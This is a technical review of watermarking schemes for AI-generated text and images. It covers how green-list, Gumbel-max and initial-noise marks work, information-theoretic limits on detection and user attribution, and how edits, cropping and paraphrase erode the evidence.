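# Robustness of text and image watermarks to edits, cropping and paraphrase: theoretical limits and working schemes

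## What is a watermark, and what can happen to it?

A watermark for AI-generated content is a hidden signal in a text or image that lets anyone with the secret key recognise it as the output of a particular AI system. A program called the detector uses the key to compute a score and report whether the signal is present. A watermarking scheme includes both the method for adding the signal and the method for detecting it. Researchers have published many schemes, but a scheme counts as deployed only if it runs in a product, as one does in Google's Gemini.

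Instead of watermarking, a company could store everything its model writes and check texts against that record later. Scott Aaronson's *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* describes two problems with this approach. Answering a query could reveal how other people use the model, and a database cannot distinguish text that only this model would write from text that anyone might, such as a list of the first hundred primes.

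### How a key steers the choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities $p_k = e^{l_k} / \sum_i e^{l_i}$. The software around the network then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Most text watermarks act on this draw. Often several words would fit about equally well, and an outsider cannot tell why one of them was drawn.

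*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the green-list method, which raises the probability of some tokens at each step. Before choosing a token, the program computes a hash (a random-looking number) from the preceding token and, in the private version, a secret key. The hash seeds a random split of the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction $\gamma$ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. The program adds a constant $\delta$ to the logit of every green token, then samples as usual. Setting $\delta = 2$ multiplies the odds of any green token against any red one by about 7.4.

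The detector needs neither the model nor the prompt. It rebuilds the split at each position and counts the green tokens, $G$. Someone writing without the key hits the green list about a fraction $\gamma$ of the time, so a text of $T$ tokens should contain about $\gamma T$ of them, and

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

measures the surplus in standard deviations. One marked passage of 36 tokens, with a quarter of the vocabulary green, should have held 9 green tokens by chance and held 28. The probability of that is about 6 in 10<sup>14</sup>. A detector that flags everything above $z = 4$ should wrongly flag about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000.

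The tilt only works where several next tokens are plausible. After "Barack" a model is nearly certain to write "Obama", and a modest bonus to some other word changes nothing. This freedom is usually measured by entropy, the average unpredictability of the next token, which theorists count in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 passages of 200 tokens with a small model, $\delta = 2$ and half the vocabulary green, and 98.4% scored above $z = 4$. Most of the passages that didn't had low entropy, and many of those looked like human writing the model had memorised.

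Adding $\delta$ changes the model's probabilities and so slightly changes its writing. The Gumbel-max method, which Aaronson and the engineer Hendrik Kirchner developed at OpenAI, leaves the probabilities unchanged. Aaronson said in a later talk, *Theory and AI Alignment*, that people found it counterintuitive that the scheme changes only how the software uses the probabilities. The key supplies the randomness that the software would otherwise take from an ordinary random number generator.

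*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a scheme from Meta, describes the steps for choosing each token. A keyed function takes the last few tokens and assigns every candidate token $v$ a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1, which looks uniformly random to anyone without the key. The scheme then picks the token with the largest $R_v^{1/p_v}$, where $p_v$ is the probability the language model gives that token. Suppose one token has probability 0.9 and another 0.1. If their numbers are 0.5 and 0.8, the likely token wins, 0.46 to 0.11. If the unlikely token's number is 0.99 instead, it wins, 0.90 to 0.46. Over random values of $R_v$, each token is chosen with probability exactly $p_v$. This is because the token with the largest $R_v^{1/p_v}$ also has the smallest $-\ln R_v / p_v$, which follows an exponential distribution with rate $p_v$. The smallest of several independent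 exponentials belongs to $v$ with probability proportional to its rate, and the rates sum to 1.

But the chosen tokens tend to have high numbers, and very high ones when the token was unlikely. The detector recomputes the number $R_t$ for each token in the text and adds up $S = -\sum_t \ln(1 - R_t)$. In unmarked text each term averages 1, so $S$ is close to $T$, the number of tokens. Its exact distribution is a gamma distribution, which gives the false-positive rate for any threshold. For marked text the expected score is at least $T + 0.64H$, where $H$ is the total entropy of the passage in nats. For 200 tokens at half a nat each, the expected marked score is therefore at least about 264, while unmarked text averages 200 with a standard deviation of 14.

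In the formulation of *Token-Level Attribution of Multi-Mode LLM Watermarks* (2026), the draw follows the model's probabilities exactly at positions where the preceding few tokens have not occurred before. When those tokens recur, the function returns the same numbers, so the same word is likely to be chosen again. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) asked a model for lists while hashing only one preceding token, and the model repeated itself. A fixed key also gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, which Sander and colleagues address by switching at random between two keys.

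Kuditipudi and colleagues replace the hash with a key that is a long sequence of random numbers. Each new token uses the next number in the sequence, starting from a random offset. They call a scheme distortion-free if, averaged over the key, its text has exactly the same distribution as the model's ordinary text. Their scheme is distortion-free for a single response if the sequence is at least as long as the response. Whether the randomness comes from neighbouring words or from a separate sequence greatly affects how well a watermark survives edits.

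### How images carry a mark

A post-hoc watermark is added to a finished image, whether a model or a camera made it. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, trace the modern form to a system called HiDDeN. One neural network embeds a message in an image and another reads it back, and the two are trained to keep the image close to the original and recover the message. To make the watermark more robust, developers can apply simulated damage to the marked image during training, before the second network reads it. StegaStamp, for instance, trains on distortions that imitate photographing a picture in the real world. Cao and colleagues consider it a basic weakness that post-hoc watermarks are added after the image is made, because nothing ties them to its content.

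An initial-noise watermark is there before the image is. A diffusion model, the kind behind most image generators, starts from a field of random numbers and removes noise step by step until a picture emerges. With a deterministic version of this procedure, the same noise and prompt always lead to the same picture, and one can run the steps backwards to get an estimate of the starting noise. Tree-Ring, one of the early schemes of this kind, writes a pattern of rings into the frequency spectrum of that noise; its detector runs the generation backwards and looks for the rings. The mark therefore shapes the whole composition, and no particular pixels hold it. (Other schemes retrain the generator itself so that all its pictures come out marked.)

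### Four tasks

*Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) arranges the uses of a watermark in levels. The lowest is detection, which decides whether a mark is present. Attribution identifies which of $N$ users' keys produced the content. It is harder because the true key has to stand out against every other key, any of which might match by chance, and the length of text it needs grows with the logarithm of $N$. Extraction recovers a hidden message, the payload, of a given number of bits. It is closely related to attribution, since a 20-bit payload is enough to give each of a million users a separate number.

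Localization means identifying which part of the content carries the mark, or which part someone has altered. Li and colleagues note that one can invert a Tree-Ring image and point to the rings in the noise, whereas no single token in a green-list text is the mark, since unmarked text has plenty of green tokens too. They compare asking which tokens carry the mark to asking which molecules of a warm gas carry its temperature.

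A detector therefore can't identify individual marked words, but it can locate marked passages if each is long enough to have its own surplus. Sander and colleagues hid 400 marked tokens in Wikipedia text and scored each document as a whole. Once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens, the result was no longer significant even at the 1% level. A search over windows of different sizes still found the passage in a document of 12,000 tokens.

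### What can happen to the content afterwards

To read a watermark, a detector needs the symbols the scheme chose and the correct match between each symbol and its piece of the key. Changes to the content damage the symbols, the matching, or both.

An edit replaces, inserts or deletes a token. The edit rate $\varepsilon$ is the share of tokens edited, and the edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-token edits that turns one into the other. A replacement destroys one symbol and leaves every other token in its place. An insertion or deletion shifts every token after it, so some information about position is lost too. In schemes that hash the preceding tokens, an edit also affects the tokens that follow. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that if the hash covers five tokens and half the vocabulary is green, changing one token scrambles the lists for the next five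 and turns about 2.5 of them red. Compression and added noise are the image equivalents of replacement, since they alter pixel values without moving anything.

Cropping, such as quoting a paragraph from the middle of an essay or posting one corner of a picture, leaves the surviving symbols intact but removes the information about where they were in the original. For text, a hash of neighbouring words largely solves this, because the detector can check each token from the few before it and loses only the first few tokens of the excerpt. With a key sequence, the detector has to find the position again. In the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues, it slides the text along the whole sequence and keeps the best match. It compares them using a form of edit distance that tolerates gaps, so the same search also handles insertions and deletions. Searching the whole sequence takes more computation and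 creates more opportunities for a match by chance.

Paraphrase keeps a text's meaning but changes its wording, which destroys both the symbols and their positions. Aaronson expected the watermark signal to survive a few inserted or deleted words, or reordered sentences, but conceded that it would not survive a rewrite by another AI. He later described an easier attack, in which someone asks for a term paper in French and puts it through a translation program. But when Kuditipudi and colleagues translated English passages into French and back, large chunks often came back word for word, though translating through Russian did more damage.

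The image counterpart of paraphrase is regeneration, in which a generative model redraws the picture with similar content. Schemes that aim to survive paraphrase or regeneration usually tie the mark to the meaning of the sentence or picture, and are called semantic watermarks.

No watermarking scheme survives every change, so Cao and colleagues define robustness relative to a stated class of changes that leave the image useful. Calling a watermark robust therefore means little unless we know which changes its developers tried.

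### How researchers report robustness

The most informative measure of detection is the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of unmarked content that the detector wrongly flags. Researchers set the threshold to hold that rate at, say, 0.1%, then report how much marked content the detector still catches. At that setting, Sander and colleagues caught 63.3% on 6,000 short, unedited answers in five languages.

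Many papers report the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead. It equals the probability that a random marked item scores higher than a random unmarked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. If marked and unmarked scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 catches 50% of marked items at a false-positive rate of 1%, about 22% at 0.1%, and under 1% at one in a million.

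For marks with a payload, papers report bit accuracy, the share of message bits read correctly. Random guessing gives 50%. If the bits read from an unmarked image are random, a detector looking for one known 32-bit message must require at least 30 matching bits to keep false positives below one in a million. An average accuracy of 90% is about 29 bits, which falls short of that threshold.

Image papers also report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures in decibels how far the marked picture departs from the original. On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, 40 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 2.5 and 30 dB to about 8. PSNR suits post-hoc marks but not initial-noise marks, because with those there is no unmarked original to compare with.

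When few documents are watermarked, a 1% false-positive rate can make most flags wrong, even though it produces only a few errors in a laboratory test of a few hundred texts. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a million documents, of which 0.1% are marked. A detector that catches 90% of marked texts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others produces about 900 correct flags and 999 false ones. With a 1% false-positive rate, there would be nearly 10,000 false flags, and only about one flag in twelve would be right. Attribution, which means identifying whose key marked a text, produces more false matches because each extra key is another chance to match by accident. With 1,000 independent keys and a 0.1% error rate for each, 63% of unmarked texts would match at least one key.

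The formula for the threshold is not fully reliable either. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) tested detectors on 100,000 Wikipedia passages with ten keys, a million tests per setting, and found false-positive rates far above what the $z$ formula predicts. Hashing more of the preceding tokens narrowed the gap, but reliable figures needed windows much longer than eight tokens, and long windows make a mark easy to break by editing. Repeated phrases cause part of the error because they repeat the same chance score, and counting each phrase once removes that part. Sander and colleagues do so, and on a million unmarked passages their measured rate never exceeded the nominal one.

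Information theory now gives fairly exact figures for how much unaltered content each of the four tasks requires. How well can these tasks still be done after people edit, crop and paraphrase the content? Is robustness, more than information, the main problem left?

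## How much can an unedited text reveal about its source?

An unedited text may be too short for a detector with the right keys to tell that a model wrote it, and a text long enough for that may still be too short to identify the user. Li and colleagues calculate how many tokens each task needs. Most of their formulas follow from the amount of information the text contains about a secret $S$, which may be the user's identity, a payload or both.

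### Information about the secret

The entropy $H(S)$ measures a reader's uncertainty about the secret $S$ before seeing the text $X$, and $H(S \mid X)$ measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference, $I(S;X) = H(S) - H(S \mid X)$, is the mutual information. If the secret is one of eight equally likely users, the reader starts with $\ln 8 = 2.08$ nats of uncertainty. A text that narrows these to two equally likely users leaves $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats, so it gives 1.39 nats of information about the user.

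Because a model writes one token at a time, the total splits into one contribution per token:

$$I(S;X) = \sum_t \nu(t), \qquad \nu(t) = I(S; X_t \mid X_{<t}).$$

Here $\nu(t)$ is the information that the token at position $t$ adds for a reader who already has the earlier tokens. Li and colleagues call the sequence of these values the information profile.

In one example, the text is two coin flips and the secret is one bit. The scheme chooses the first flip at random, then makes the second match it if the bit is 0 and differ if the bit is 1. The first flip carries no information about the bit, so $\nu(1) = 0$. The two flips together reveal it, so $\nu(2) = \ln 2$. Someone who doesn't know the rule sees two fair flips.

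But for any one value of the bit, the two flips are far from independent. Like every distortion-free watermark, the example leaves the probabilities unchanged only on average over keys. The proof in *SimpleMark* (2026) shows that a scheme could embed nothing if each individual key had to leave the model's word probabilities exactly unchanged.

The secret affects the text only through the key, and only while the model is writing, so no later analysis can recover more information than the total of the profile. The restrictions on a scheme limit that total in different ways.

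A scheme with a distortion budget $\Delta$ may shift each token's probabilities by at most $\Delta$ in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\ln(\text{marked probability}/\text{ordinary probability})$ over the tokens that the marked model writes. Each token therefore adds at most $\Delta$ nats of evidence on average, and $n$ tokens add at most $n\Delta$. For a distortion-free scheme, the limit is the entropy of the text, about $nh$ nats, where the entropy rate $h$ is the average entropy per token.

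A scheme could instead change a few tokens drastically. The positions that carry the mark are its footprint, and a footprint of $m$ positions holds at most $m \ln q$ nats if the vocabulary has $q$ tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, two positions are enough to identify any one of a billion users. Li and colleagues include such a scheme only to show that it is mathematically possible. The text would open with two odd words that anyone could delete.

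### What each task costs

Naming one of $N$ equally likely users means resolving $\ln N$ nats of uncertainty. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts any shortfall into a minimum error rate. With a distortion budget,

$$P_{\text{error}} \ge 1 - \frac{n\Delta + \ln 2}{\ln N}.$$

For a billion users, $\ln N$ is 20.7. If each token gives at most $\Delta = 0.1$ nats of information about the user, a 100-token text gives at most 10 nats, and any attribution method will name the wrong user at least 48% of the time. Reliable attribution therefore needs on the order of $\log N/\Delta$ tokens.

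Detection only has to decide between two possibilities. Evidence for the mark builds up at about $\Delta$ nats per token, and a false-positive rate of $\alpha$ requires about $\ln(1/\alpha)$ nats, so the length is about $\ln(1/\alpha)/\Delta$ whatever the number of users. Extraction of an $\ell$-bit payload works like attribution among $2^\ell$ users. Up to constant factors, the lengths are:

| Task | Distortion budget $\Delta$ | Distortion-free, entropy rate $h$ |
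|---|---|---|
| Detection | $1/\Delta$ | $\lambda/h$, for a false-positive rate of $2^{-\lambda}$ |
| Attribution among $N$ users | $\log N/\Delta$ | $\log N/h$ |
| Extraction of $\ell$ bits | $\ell/\Delta$ | $\ell/h$ |

Attribution and extraction share the text's information capacity. If a text can carry 30 nats, identifying one of a billion users takes 20.7 nats and leaves 9.3 nats, or about 13 bits, for a payload.

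Both detection rates in the table come from earlier research, the distortion-free one from work by Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir on undetectable watermarks. The lower bound of $\log N/\Delta$ is a special case of earlier results on fingerprinting, the practice of giving each customer a slightly different copy of a film or file. In the distortion-budget column, Li and colleagues conjecture that a scheme can reach the attribution and extraction lengths for all sources, but they have proved this only for sources in which correlations fade with distance and no token is too improbable.

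*Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is one of the papers cited for the $1/\Delta$ rate, but its own theorem concerns distortion-free marks and uses the entropy per token, $h$. When $h$ is small, the best possible detector needs about $\ln(1/h)/h$ tokens, whereas the known guarantees for earlier schemes grew as $1/h^2$. The square arises in the Gumbel-max score because, over $n$ tokens, the surplus from the watermark grows in proportion to $nh$ while the random variation grows as $\sqrt{n}$, so the surplus stands out only once $n$ is on the order of $1/h^2$. At $h = 0.1$, ignoring constant factors, the earlier guarantees require 100 tokens and the best possible detector needs about 23.

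Huang and colleagues also tested their scheme on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, with a false-positive rate of 2%. When they sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities, their scheme needed an average of 15 tokens to detect the watermark, compared with 93 for the Gumbel-max method and 136 for the green-list method. Unlike the other detectors, however, theirs needed the model and the prompt. They also didn't test it on edited text.

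### Detection and attribution with a green list

Li and colleagues measured the gap between detection and attribution on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. They watermarked its text using a green list with a quarter of the vocabulary and a bonus of 2. 62% of the tokens were green under the true key, and about 25% under any other key. The length needed for detection levelled off near 28 tokens, however many users there were. The attribution length, at which the decoder names the right user half the time, grew from 16 tokens with $2^8$ users to 61 tokens with $2^{28}$ (about 270 million).

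The theory predicts this slope well. The KL divergence between a coin that lands heads 62% of the time and one that lands heads 25% of the time is 0.305 nats. Doubling the number of users adds $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats of uncertainty, which should take $0.69/0.305 \approx 2.3$ more tokens to resolve, and the measured increase was also 2.3.

Identifying the right user only half the time is a loose standard, which is why the length needed for 256 users is shorter than the length at which detection levels off. On these numbers, the attribution length passes 28 tokens at roughly 10,000 users. With more users than that, a passage can be clearly machine-written while the decoder still identifies the wrong user more than half the time.

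The formula $\log N/\Delta$ is also only a lower bound on the length needed for attribution. In a simulation with coin flips, Li and colleagues gave each of 4,096 users a random code that determined which flips to bias from 50% heads to 58%. The budget $\Delta$ is 0.013 nats per flip, so the lower bound is about 650 flips. At 1,400 flips, the detector caught 99% of marked sequences, but attribution was correct only 28% of the time. At 2,200 flips, it was correct 55% of the time. Attribution needs more flips than the bound because the decoder has to tell biased flips from fair ones, and each flip provides only about a quarter of $\Delta$ in information.

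Detection needs few tokens in a large population only if all the marked texts share a signal that the detector can look for. If every user has a separate key and the marked texts share no such signal, the detector must try all $N$ keys. Keeping the overall false-positive rate at $\alpha$ then takes about $\ln(N/\alpha)/\Delta$ tokens, which grows with $\log N$. To prove the gap, Li and colleagues therefore assume that marked text averaged over all the keys still differs detectably from ordinary text.

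### Why attribution takes log N/h tokens

Li and colleagues prove the length for distortion-free marks by constructing a scheme and a decoder. Each user gets an independent key, which has one random number between 0 and 1 for each token of the text. At each step, the scheme divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the tokens in the vocabulary, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. It then writes the token whose stretch contains the key's next number. The prompt and the key together determine the entire text.

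The decoder has the model, the prompt and the full list of keys. It first computes the text's surprisal,

$$\iota(X) = -\ln p(X) = -\sum_t \ln p(X_t \mid X_{<t}),$$

which is large when the model was unlikely to write that exact text. If the surprisal exceeds $\tau = \ln(N/\delta)$, the decoder looks for a key that would have produced the text token for token and returns its owner. Otherwise it returns no name. The number $\delta$ is the acceptable risk of naming an innocent user.

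An innocent user's key produces exactly one text for this prompt, so the decoder can name that user only if this text matches the real author's and has a surprisal above $\tau$, meaning a probability below $e^{-\tau} = \delta/N$. The chance of naming a given innocent user is therefore below $\delta/N$, and the chance of naming any innocent user is below $\delta$. These bounds hold for any model and any text length. They also hold for text that a person wrote, as long as the keys are independent of it, because a random key reproduces a given text $X$ with probability $p(X)$, which is below $\delta/N$ whenever the decoder names someone.

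The author's own key always fits, so the decoder fails only when the surprisal is too low. Marked text is an ordinary sample from the model, and over a long text the surprisal per token settles at $h$. The text therefore crosses the threshold at around

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{h}.$$

No decoder can do much better, because $n$ tokens carry at most about $nh$ nats of information, and identifying one of $N$ sources takes $\ln N$ nats. Any decoder therefore needs at least about $(\ln N)/h$ tokens. As $N$ grows, the ratio between the number of tokens that suffices and this minimum tends to 1.

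The surprisal per token converges to $h$ only if the source does not split into separate regimes. Li and colleagues give the example of a source that outputs only zeros with probability one half and fair coin flips otherwise. Its average entropy is positive, but no decoder can tell apart the users who got zeros.

Li and colleagues describe $\log N/h$ as, to their knowledge, the first tight rate in terms of entropy for attribution among many users. Two months earlier, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) had proved in *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes* that the most message information a distortion-free mark can carry per token equals the entropy rate. A message can be a user's number, so the new contribution is narrower than Li and colleagues' description suggests. They add a decoder for independent user keys and a guarantee for each innocent user.

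He and colleagues also give the smallest possible error for a text of fixed length. If the false-positive rate is $\alpha$ and there are $N$ messages, it is

$$\sum_x \left(p(x) - \frac{\alpha}{N}\right)_+,$$

where the sum runs over all possible texts and negative terms count as zero. A text adds to the error only if its surprisal is below $\ln(N/\alpha)$, which is the threshold of the surprisal decoder with $\alpha$ in place of $\delta$.

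### Why counting the matching keys gives a longer length

A simpler decoder would return any key that fits the text. To analyse it, one would naturally count the innocent keys that fit by accident and ask when the expected count drops below one. Any single innocent key fits the text $X$ with probability $p(X)$. Averaged over all the texts the model might write, that becomes $\sum_X p(X)^2$. If the tokens are independent, this equals $e^{-n r_2}$, where

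$$r_2 = -\ln \sum_x p(x)^2$$

is the collision rate, and the expected number of false matches is $(N-1)e^{-n r_2}$. It drops below one at $n \approx \log N/r_2$. Since $r_2$ is never larger than $h$, this length is never shorter than $\log N/h$.

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. Its entropy rate is 0.325 nats per flip and its collision rate is 0.198. With $2^{32}$ users, or about 4.3 billion, the surprisal threshold gives about 68 flips and the count gives about 112. (The 68 leaves out the allowance for $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$ that adds about nine flips.)

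At 68 flips the expected number of false matches is still about 5,900, but a few unusually predictable sequences account for most of that average. A run of 68 tails has a probability of about 1 in 1,300 and fits some 3.3 million innocent keys, so it alone contributes more than two fifths of the average. For a typical sequence, the expected number of false matches is only about one, and nine more flips reduce it to about 0.05. The surprisal decoder returns no name for the run of tails, because its surprisal is only 7 nats, so the sequences that inflate the average don't lead it to name innocent people.

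Li and colleagues ran simulations with this coin and up to $2^{32}$ users. At every length they tried, the surprisal decoder wrongly identified any given innocent user at no more than 11% of the permitted rate $\delta/N$. Without the threshold, the rate was roughly 10 to 10,000 times $\delta/N$.

The saving is smaller at realistic sizes than the ratio of 112 to 68 suggests. At 77 flips the average surprisal only just reaches the threshold, so the decoder returns no name about half the time. A better decoder would hardly help, because any scheme has an error of at least 46% at this length by the formula from He and colleagues. The surprisal decoder needs about 113 flips to name the user 94% of the time. The law $\log N/h$ applies as the number of users grows without limit, when random fluctuations in the surprisal become small relative to the threshold.

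### A billion users

On GPT-2, Li and colleagues ran the Gumbel-max method and measured an entropy rate of 3.81 nats per token and a collision rate of 2.36. Unmarked text gave nearly the same values, 3.76 and 2.33, as expected if the method is distortion-free. They also tried 8,000 independent keys on one fixed context. Each of the 20 most likely tokens appeared with a frequency within 0.006 of the model's probability for it. An unrelated key therefore matches a token by chance with the probability that the argument assumes.

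For a billion users and $\delta = 0.001$, the threshold is $\ln(10^{12}) = 27.6$ nats. Reaching it takes 7.3 tokens on average at 3.81 nats per token, and 11.7 at 2.36. At the higher rate, then, about seven tokens are enough on average to pick one person out of a billion, with less than one chance in a thousand of naming someone else. These lengths are calculated from measured rates, since Li and colleagues did not run the surprisal decoder on GPT-2. As with the coin, many seven-token passages will fall short of the threshold.

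The ratio $h/r_2$ hardly changes between models. It was 1.61 for GPT-2, 1.60 for Pythia-410M and 1.57 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, although the three have different training data and vocabularies. The fall in the entropy rate from 3.80 to 2.34 nats matters more in practice. The same billion users would need about 12 tokens at 2.34 nats and about 55 at half a nat.

### What the short lengths assume

The surprisal decoder needs the probability of every token, which requires the same model and prompt. A detector usually has only the text and the key. *ArcMark* (Gilani, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much less a decoder can read without the probabilities in a simplified case where two tokens, picked at random from a large vocabulary, are equally likely at each step. Each token then has 1 bit of entropy, and a decoder could read up to 1 bit from it with the probabilities, but at most about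 0.28 bits without them.

Gilani and colleagues' working scheme is even further from the limit. It recovers a message of several bytes from a few hundred tokens. Unmarked text from one of the models they used, Qwen3-8B, had a perplexity of around 4. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token, so the entropy rate should be near 1.4 nats per token. At that rate a 3-byte message needs about 12 tokens in principle, or about 43 if real text lost the same share as the simplified case. However, they judge the scheme by a strict measure, the share of messages recovered without a single wrong bit. A decoder that gets each bit right 99% of the time, independently, recovers only 79% of 24-bit messages in full.

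Computing time is another obstacle, because the surprisal decoder has to check every user's key. In *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024) considered this too slow for a service like ChatGPT, which then reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users. Their scheme writes each user's number in binary and keeps two keys for each binary digit, one for 0 and one for 1. It marks the text with the keys that match the digits of the user's number. A billion users need 30 digits and so 60 keys. A short excerpt is enough to show that the model wrote the text, but a longer one is needed to identify the user. Cohen and colleagues do not give a length in terms of $h$. The number of separate blocks of text their guarantee requires grows with the number of digits, so the faster search requires a longer text. They also allow for users who pool their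 outputs to hide who wrote what, whereas the formula $\log N/h$ assumes that each user acts alone.

The most fragile assumption is exact alignment. The surprisal decoder accepts a key only if it reproduces the text token for token, so if someone replaces a single word, the decoder rejects even the author's key and identifies no one. Li and colleagues leave open whether a decoder that tolerates edits could still work with $\log N/h$ tokens.

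## What do replaced, inserted and deleted words do to the evidence?

A single changed word defeats the surprisal decoder, but most practical detectors add up evidence from many tokens, so editing removes the watermark gradually. The rate depends on how the detector matches each token to its piece of the key.

In a scheme that hashes the previous $c$ tokens (the context), replacing one token removes the evidence at that position and scrambles the key for the next $c$ positions.

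### How many positions survive

A position keeps its mark only if its own token and all $c$ tokens before it are intact. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) uses the same rule to label the surviving positions in its experiments. If an editor replaces each token independently with probability $\varepsilon$, the surviving share is

$$s = (1-\varepsilon)^{c+1}.$$

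With 30% of tokens replaced, 49% of positions survive when $c = 1$ and only 17% when $c = 4$.

The GPT-2 green list described earlier shows what this costs in length. Under the true key 62% of the tokens were green, against 25% by chance. After editing, the expected surplus shrinks to $0.37s$ per token while the random variation stays about the same, so the expected score is

$$z \approx \frac{0.37\,s\,\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}} \approx 0.85\,s\sqrt{T},$$

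and it reaches 4 at about $T = 22/s^2$ tokens:

| Share of tokens replaced | $c = 0$ | $c = 1$ | $c = 2$ | $c = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 10% | 27 | 33 | 41 | 63 |
| 30% | 45 | 91 | 190 | 780 |
| 50% | 88 | 350 | 1,400 | 22,000 |

At these lengths the average score only just reaches the threshold, so the detector misses about half of marked texts. Catching 95% of marked texts takes roughly twice as many tokens.

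The formula assumes that the edits are scattered. Someone who rewrites only one paragraph may change 30% of the tokens and still leave nearly 70% of the positions intact, whatever the context length.

Insertions and deletions also do less damage than replacements in such a scheme. An inserted token breaks the contexts of the next $c$ tokens but removes nothing, and a deleted token leaves no noise in its place. In a 200-token text with a context of two tokens and an edit rate of 20%, replacement leaves about 102 intact positions out of 200, deletion about 102 out of 160, and insertion about 128 out of 240. In *WEAVEMARK*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a scheme with this context length that hides a 16-bit message. They recovered the whole message from 40.7% of texts after replacements, 73.0% after deletions and 84.5% after insertions, which is the order one would expect from these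 counts.

### The square law

The square in $22/s^2$ appears because the surplus falls in proportion to $s$ while the noise does not. The KL divergence per token also falls roughly as $s^2$. In the GPT-2 example it was 0.305 nats before editing. Replacing 30% of tokens with $c = 1$ gives $s = 0.49$, which lowers the green share to 43% and the divergence to 0.078 nats. That is about a quarter of the original, close to $s^2 = 0.24$.

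*Catch-22* (Pratihar and Mukhopadhyay, ICML, 2026) states this as a contraction law for every scheme that marks individual tokens. A scheme's usable KL budget is the total divergence between marked and unmarked text, summed over the tokens, that it can use while staying within a limit on how visible the mark is to people without the key. Edits shrink this budget with the square of the share of tokens that survive. For schemes that mark whole sentences by their meaning, the loss depends on how often an edit pushes a sentence into a different category of meaning.

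A provider could try to compensate with a stronger mark. When 49% of positions survive, it would need about four times the evidence per token to detect the mark in a text of the same length. But any scheme that changes the model's probabilities leaves a statistical trace that grows with the length of the text, and a stronger mark makes that trace easier to find without the key. Pratihar and Mukhopadhyay therefore describe a trilemma among robustness, stealth and reliable verification. Distortion-free schemes avoid the trace, but they have no bias to increase, and the entropy of the text limits how much evidence they can carry.

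Their experiments with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B agree with the theory under paraphrasing attacks. This is a looser check than a test with controlled replacement rates, because a paraphrase changes words, order and length together. They also propose a rule that estimates the edit rate and picks a scheme to suit it. The rule adds a scheme's AUC at that edit rate to a term that falls as its $z$-score rises, and it obtained the highest total among eight watermark families on both models. This is weak evidence, because a rule that selects on a score should do well on that score. A provider also has to choose the scheme before anyone edits the text, and different readers may edit the same text by very different amounts.

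### Short contexts, fixed lists and alignment

The simplest remedy is to hash fewer context tokens. Park and colleagues varied only the context length in their scheme. With 20% of tokens replaced, recovery of the full 16-bit message fell from 40.7% at a context of two tokens to 21.4% at three and 9.9% at four. On unedited text, recovery was about 99% at all three lengths.

However, shorter contexts recur more often. To keep the probabilities undistorted, the scheme must leave a token unmarked whenever its context has already appeared. It marked 86.6% of tokens with a context of two and 97.2% with a context of four. The unmarked tokens did no harm in texts of 200 tokens, but they would matter in a short text with a long message.

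A shorter context also makes the mark less secret. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) notes that longer contexts hide the mark better because they repeat less. With a short context, the same word lists recur, and an observer who collects enough marked text can infer which words the key favours, then remove the mark or forge it in text the model never wrote. *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* (2025) describes this conflict between surviving removal and resisting forgery as a widely accepted feature of schemes that change the model's probabilities.

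The Unigram scheme sets $c = 0$, so it uses one green list for the entire text. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) describes this choice as maximising resilience to edits. Each replacement then affects exactly one position, and the GPT-2 example needs 45 tokens instead of 91 at 30% replacement. But the mark is a fixed preference for certain words, so anyone who compares word frequencies in marked and ordinary text can start to reconstruct the list.

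The key sequence of Kuditipudi and colleagues avoids a fixed list but still does not depend on neighbouring words, so a replacement again destroys the evidence at only one position. To handle insertions and deletions, their detector uses the alignment search described earlier, which uses edit distance to compare every block of $k$ tokens in the text with every stretch of $k$ numbers in the key.

On OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, two older open models, the method reliably detected the watermark from 35 tokens at a 1% false-positive rate, even after random replacements, insertions and deletions had corrupted 40–50% of the tokens. If half of the tokens were replaced, a hash of four tokens would leave about 3% of positions intact.

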